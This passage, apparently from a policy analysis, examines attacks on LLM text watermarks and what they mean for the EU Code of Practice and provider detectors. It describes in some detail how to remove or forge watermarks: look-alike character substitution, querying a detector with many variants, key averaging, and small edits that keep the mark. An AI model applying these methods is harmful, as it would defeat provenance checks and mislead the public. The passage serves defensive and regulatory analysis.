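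A determined forger can also get around the new noise. Pang and colleagues note that replacing several tokens at once has a larger effect on the score, though this takes many more queries. An attacker could probably compare two candidate tokens across many versions of a text that differ in an unrelated word, since each version would get its own noise. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' earlier advice to watch for users who submit many slight variants would apply here.

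The defence does little against removal. A forger needs about 128 green tokens out of 200 and is very unlikely to get them without guidance. To remove the watermark, someone can pick tokens without regard to their colour, which leaves about 100 green ones.

Guideline 3 recommends combining the noise with query limits, identity verification and checks for unusual behaviour, to make public detection "more feasible in practice". The advice changed little between versions, apart from the new kind of noise.

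### Is a yes or no safer than a score?

A detector could simply answer yes or no. Most single-token changes wouldn't alter the answer, so the attacks above would lose their guide.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks*, studied attackers with limited access to a detector. Their attack replaces letters with look-alikes, such as "š" for "s". This typically splits a token into three or more pieces, which disrupts the watermark in all of them and in the token that follows. On texts from OPT-1.3B, random edits to 10% of the tokens removed the watermark an average of about 35% of the time across five schemes. When the researchers trained a stand-in for the detector and used it to choose which tokens to edit, the success rate rose to 65%.

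Training the stand-in took 50,000 queries, but no more than ten for any text and its variants, so a limit on queries per text would not have stopped the attack. The provider would have to limit each user's total and verify identities so that nobody could spread the queries over many accounts. Cleaning up the text before detection didn't help much either. When the attacker planned for spell-checking, character normalisation or similar defences, removal still succeeded 63% to 70% of the time. Readers did rate the altered text lower for quality, at 2.24 out of 3 compared with 2.63 for the original.

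The stand-in learned from scores, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test a yes-or-no detector, but another of their experiments indicates how well an attack on one would work. They made random versions of each text, submitted them all to the real detector and kept the one with the lowest score. This removed the KGW watermark 22% of the time with one version, 55% with ten and 87% with 500. A yes-or-no detector would have given the same results, because the attacker needs only one version that gets a "no". A more elaborate search that fully used the scores reached 91% with 500 queries, so hiding the score would have protected very few texts.

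Hiding the score should do more against forgery. A forger who starts with unwatermarked text would get "no" for almost every variant and learn nothing. But the forger could take a genuine watermarked text and edit it until it only just passes. Swapping a single token can then flip the answer, which reveals the new token's colour. In Unigram, where the green list never changes, a forger could slowly rebuild the list this way. Keyed noise would make these answers unreliable too, so a provider worried about forgery has reason to use it even if its detector returns only yes or no.

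## What the guidelines mean for marking and detection rules

Regulators want detectors that outsiders can use, because a watermark is of little use to the public if only its maker can read it. A newspaper that wanted to know whether a machine wrote a letter would have to ask every AI company and trust the answers. Fact-checkers already have this problem with images. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, notes that they must upload images by hand to each provider's own system.

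Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. A later amendment moved the date to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

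### The EU's Code of Practice

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the practical steps a company should take to comply with Article 50. The Code is voluntary and was published on 10 June 2026. Companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the others must show national authorities that their own methods are adequate. Around 190 organisations have signed, and ACS, the Australian computing association, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the signatories.

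Signatories must normally mark content with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Metadata is information attached to a file, so it can accompany a PDF or a Word document but not words in a chat window or on a web page. For this free-form text, the watermark alone is enough, and texts under 200 tokens need no mark.

Signatories must also offer a free detector. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get free access, with no limit on the number of requests. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that people don't have to try each one separately.

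As an exception, a provider may restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as journalists and researchers, because detection is less reliable for such text and could mislead people. The restriction has to end once better detectors become the state of the art.

### Which companies now watermark text

Anthropic watermarks text worldwide. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the watermark. Text from six of the older models may not reliably carry it if a developer changes certain sampling settings, so a developer can sometimes avoid the watermark without any attack. The detector is in private preview for the kinds of organisations the Code lists and for some business customers that must check their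 own output.

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published by OpenAI, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI has been more cautious than Anthropic about where it applies the mark. It planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Business API customers can switch the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, which reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark.

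Google DeepMind tried SynthID-Text on part of the traffic to Google's Gemini assistant. Gemini now uses it, according to *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. The French company Mistral published its own watermarking method in *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December 2026, the day the transition period ended.

### One watermark and no signature

Neither the Code's rules for providers nor the companies' explanations mention Pang and colleagues' three guidelines, so comparing them with the guidelines is a matter of interpretation, except for Guideline 1. A European Commission (2026) study of text marking, dated the month before the Code, makes the same point as Guideline 1, that robust techniques are vulnerable to spoofing because outsiders can edit a text without removing the mark. The study also found that no single method meets all the requirements.

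Guideline 1 warns against using a robust watermark alone as proof that a text is authentic, yet a robust watermark is all that free-form text has under the Code. The two don't directly conflict, because the AI Act is concerned only with whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and the altered Turing biography is still mostly AI-generated. But each company's detector checks for that company's own mark, so readers could easily take a positive result to mean that the company's model made the false claim.

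The Code addresses forgery. Signatories must assess how well their marks resist copying, removal, regeneration and modification attacks, and measure whether the detector can tell that someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where content came from. A single watermark score is poor at detecting such tampering, as Feng and colleagues found with SynthID-Text. Claude's watermark probably has the same weakness unless Anthropic has added a second signal. Signatories must meet the robustness requirement only "to the extent technically feasible", so a regulator could accept a watermark with this weakness for now. But schemes with two watermarks, such as Feng and colleagues' Cocktail, make it harder to argue that nothing better is feasible.

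For files, the Code comes much closer to Guideline 1, since it combines a robust watermark with a signature. But the signature is in the metadata, so it is lost when a forger copies the text out of the file or an honest reader pastes a paragraph into an email. Only the watermark then remains, and nobody can tell from the missing signature whether the words have changed.

OpenAI's results show that a watermark can be easy to remove and still offer little protection against small false edits. With a target of 1% false alarms, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. So even in favourable material, it misses about one in five passages at the shortest length the Code covers. In 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. A piggyback forger needs to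 change far less, and most forgeries that change three words, about 1% of a 400-token text, would probably keep the mark.

### What happens to old keys

The Code has no rule on how many keys a provider should use, the subject of Guideline 2. But it does require a signatory that replaces its detector to make sure that the new one still recognises content marked earlier. If that rule also covers a change of key, as seems likely, a provider whose watermark pattern is stolen can't simply switch to a new key and stop accepting the old one.

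The detector would then have to try a growing list of keys. A provider that changed keys every month for five years would have 60. To keep false alarms at 1 in 1,000, it would have to raise the z-score threshold from 3.1 to about 4.2, which is manageable. Stolen keys are a harder problem, because a thief who learned the first key could keep forging text with it for all five years. The detector could report when the matching key was in use, which would expose a forged article about later events but not a forgery on an older subject.

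Using several keys also lets an attacker remove the watermark by averaging. This may apply to textGrain, because Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical paper, told 樊 that the effects of textGrain's keys cancel out on average. The attack can work on ChatGPT only if repeated requests get different keys.

Mistral uses several hidden "keyrings" to keep answers varied. It chooses tokens by a rule mathematically equivalent to the one in Exp, a watermark that Pang and colleagues removed by repeated sampling. The same attack might work on Mistral's method if each repeated request could draw on a different keyring. The method's reported detection rate of 91% to 95%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, doesn't show whether it would resist this attack, because the rate measures how well the detector finds a watermark that is present.

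People who want unmarked text from OpenAI's models can use the API with the watermark off, which is much easier than averaging. Forgers have no similarly easy option, so defences against forgery may matter more to OpenAI at present than defences against removal.

### Free detectors and query limits

Guideline 3 recommends protecting public detectors with noise, query limits, identity checks and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Bontcheva and colleagues adopt part of this. They encourage rate limits to counter attacks on the marks, though "encouraged" measures are voluntary under the Code. They also require good cybersecurity practice wherever uncontrolled access to a detector could compromise the watermark. The provider rules don't mention noise.

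The conflict is over the groups with unlimited access. Pang, Zhang and their colleagues used up to 50,000 queries in their attacks on detectors, and a dishonest user with a researcher's account could send that many without reaching any limit. The provider can still verify users' identities, and is expected to under the Code when the content is text. Anyone caught abusing the detector could then lose access, but this deters abuse only if the provider is able to catch it.

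Privacy rules make this harder. A provider must delete submitted content immediately after checking it and can't keep a verbatim copy, although it may retain minimal data such as traffic logs for security. A traffic log would show a burst of queries, but not whether the texts were slight variants of one passage, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out as a warning sign. The provider could detect such variants by keeping a condensed fingerprint of each text for a short time, but it isn't clear whether the Code's drafters would count this as minimal data.

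The Code also lets a provider publish its detector as a specification or as software that people run on their own computers. Doing so would be hard to reconcile with Guideline 3, because the provider couldn't limit queries on those computers. With KGW or Unigram, the software would also have to contain the secret key, which would let any user forge the watermark. An online service is the only sensible choice for these schemes. The signature-based watermark that Fairoze and colleagues proposed doesn't expose a key in this way, because its detector contains no secret.

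Interoperability could also weaken the limits on an online service. Providers could comply by letting shared detection tools forward queries to them. Each provider would then see requests from the tool rather than from its users, so the tool would have to pass on users' identities or enforce the limits itself. Bontcheva and colleagues ask for safeguards against misuse but leave the design to the companies.

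The exception for free-form text reduces these risks for now. But the drafters justify it by the danger of misleading results and don't mention attackers there. Once detectors become more reliable, that justification will no longer hold, and providers may have to give the general public access. Better detectors would also give attackers clearer feedback, so providers would need Guideline 3's protections more than they do today.

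Google's SynthID Detector is an example of a public service with such limits. Google launched it in October 2026 as a standalone platform for checking content made with its own tools or those of its partners (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It works on images, video and audio, but not text. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as the partners whose marks it can detect, with Apple to follow.

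*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users have to sign in, that there are daily limits, and that the terms ban bulk checks by software. The detector returns either "detected" or "not detected", and for video and audio it also points out the segments that carry a mark. Google deletes uploads after the check but keeps a fingerprint of each file for 24 hours. Apart from noise, these conditions are close to what Guideline 3 recommends, though Google doesn't present them that way. Because of the ban on bulk checks, a newsroom that wants automatic screening would need another route, such as an API.

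OpenAI offers an API for checking images and audio, with usage limits that organisations can ask it to raise. This seems a better compromise than unlimited access, because the provider can ask why someone needs 50,000 checks. The Code's guarantee to researchers and the media gives providers less scope to ask them that.

California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires large providers to offer a free public detection tool for images, video and audio, but not for text, the hardest case. It also lets them place reasonable limits on access when there is a demonstrable risk to the security or integrity of their systems. That gives providers a clearer legal basis for query limits than the Code does. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reported that California's rules took effect in the same week of August 2026 as the EU's.

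### Who pays for a forged mark?

In one of Pang and colleagues' examples, an attacker publishes fake news that carries a provider's watermark. The story harms the people it misleads or defames, whatever its origin. The forged watermark also harms the provider, which has to explain why its detector flags a story that its model didn't write.

The provider may struggle to show that a passage was changed. Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation. This protects customers' privacy and prevents a forger from using the mark to frame a particular customer, but the provider can't use the mark to find the original answer either. A log of everything the model wrote would help, since the provider could look up the passage and show what had changed. The Code permits such logs but doesn't require them, and it gives users control over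 what a provider records, so a forger would presumably choose to leave no record.

One of the Code's rules could help a forger. It lets anyone who tests a text request the result as a digitally signed file with a timestamp and a hash (a short code computed from the exact text). The file proves that the provider's detector gave that result for that text, but it doesn't prove that the model wrote it. A forger who obtained such a file for a false story could present it as the provider's confirmation that the model wrote the story. Restricting text detectors to verified experts makes this less likely.

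In Pang and colleagues' other example, an attacker slips malicious code into public software under a provider's watermark. Code usually carries a weaker watermark than prose, but Anthropic says the mark can appear in arbitrary choices such as comments. An attacker could therefore ask for a program with long comments and then change one line of executable code. Most of the watermark would survive, and the harmful line would barely affect the detection score.

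The companies that install the software would suffer the direct loss, and its maintainers would have to clean up. Investigators might lose time on the wrong suspect. The mark should carry very little legal weight. According to Anthropic, the watermark doesn't change who is responsible for an output, and a claimant would still need evidence of who wrote the harmful line. The provider's reputation could suffer long before that evidence is found.

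Misreading a watermark can also harm people who have forged nothing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of communications staff who draft a press release themselves and use Claude to tidy or translate it. A translation carries the watermark throughout, because Claude chooses every word, but light proofreading may leave too little of the watermark to detect.

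Providers could prevent some of this harm by warning users in the detection result that someone may have edited the text since the model wrote it. The Code requires results to be clear and, where feasible, to identify the technique behind them, but it doesn't require this warning. Anthropic gives the warning on its help page, but it would do more good in the result itself, where a journalist about to blame a company would see it.
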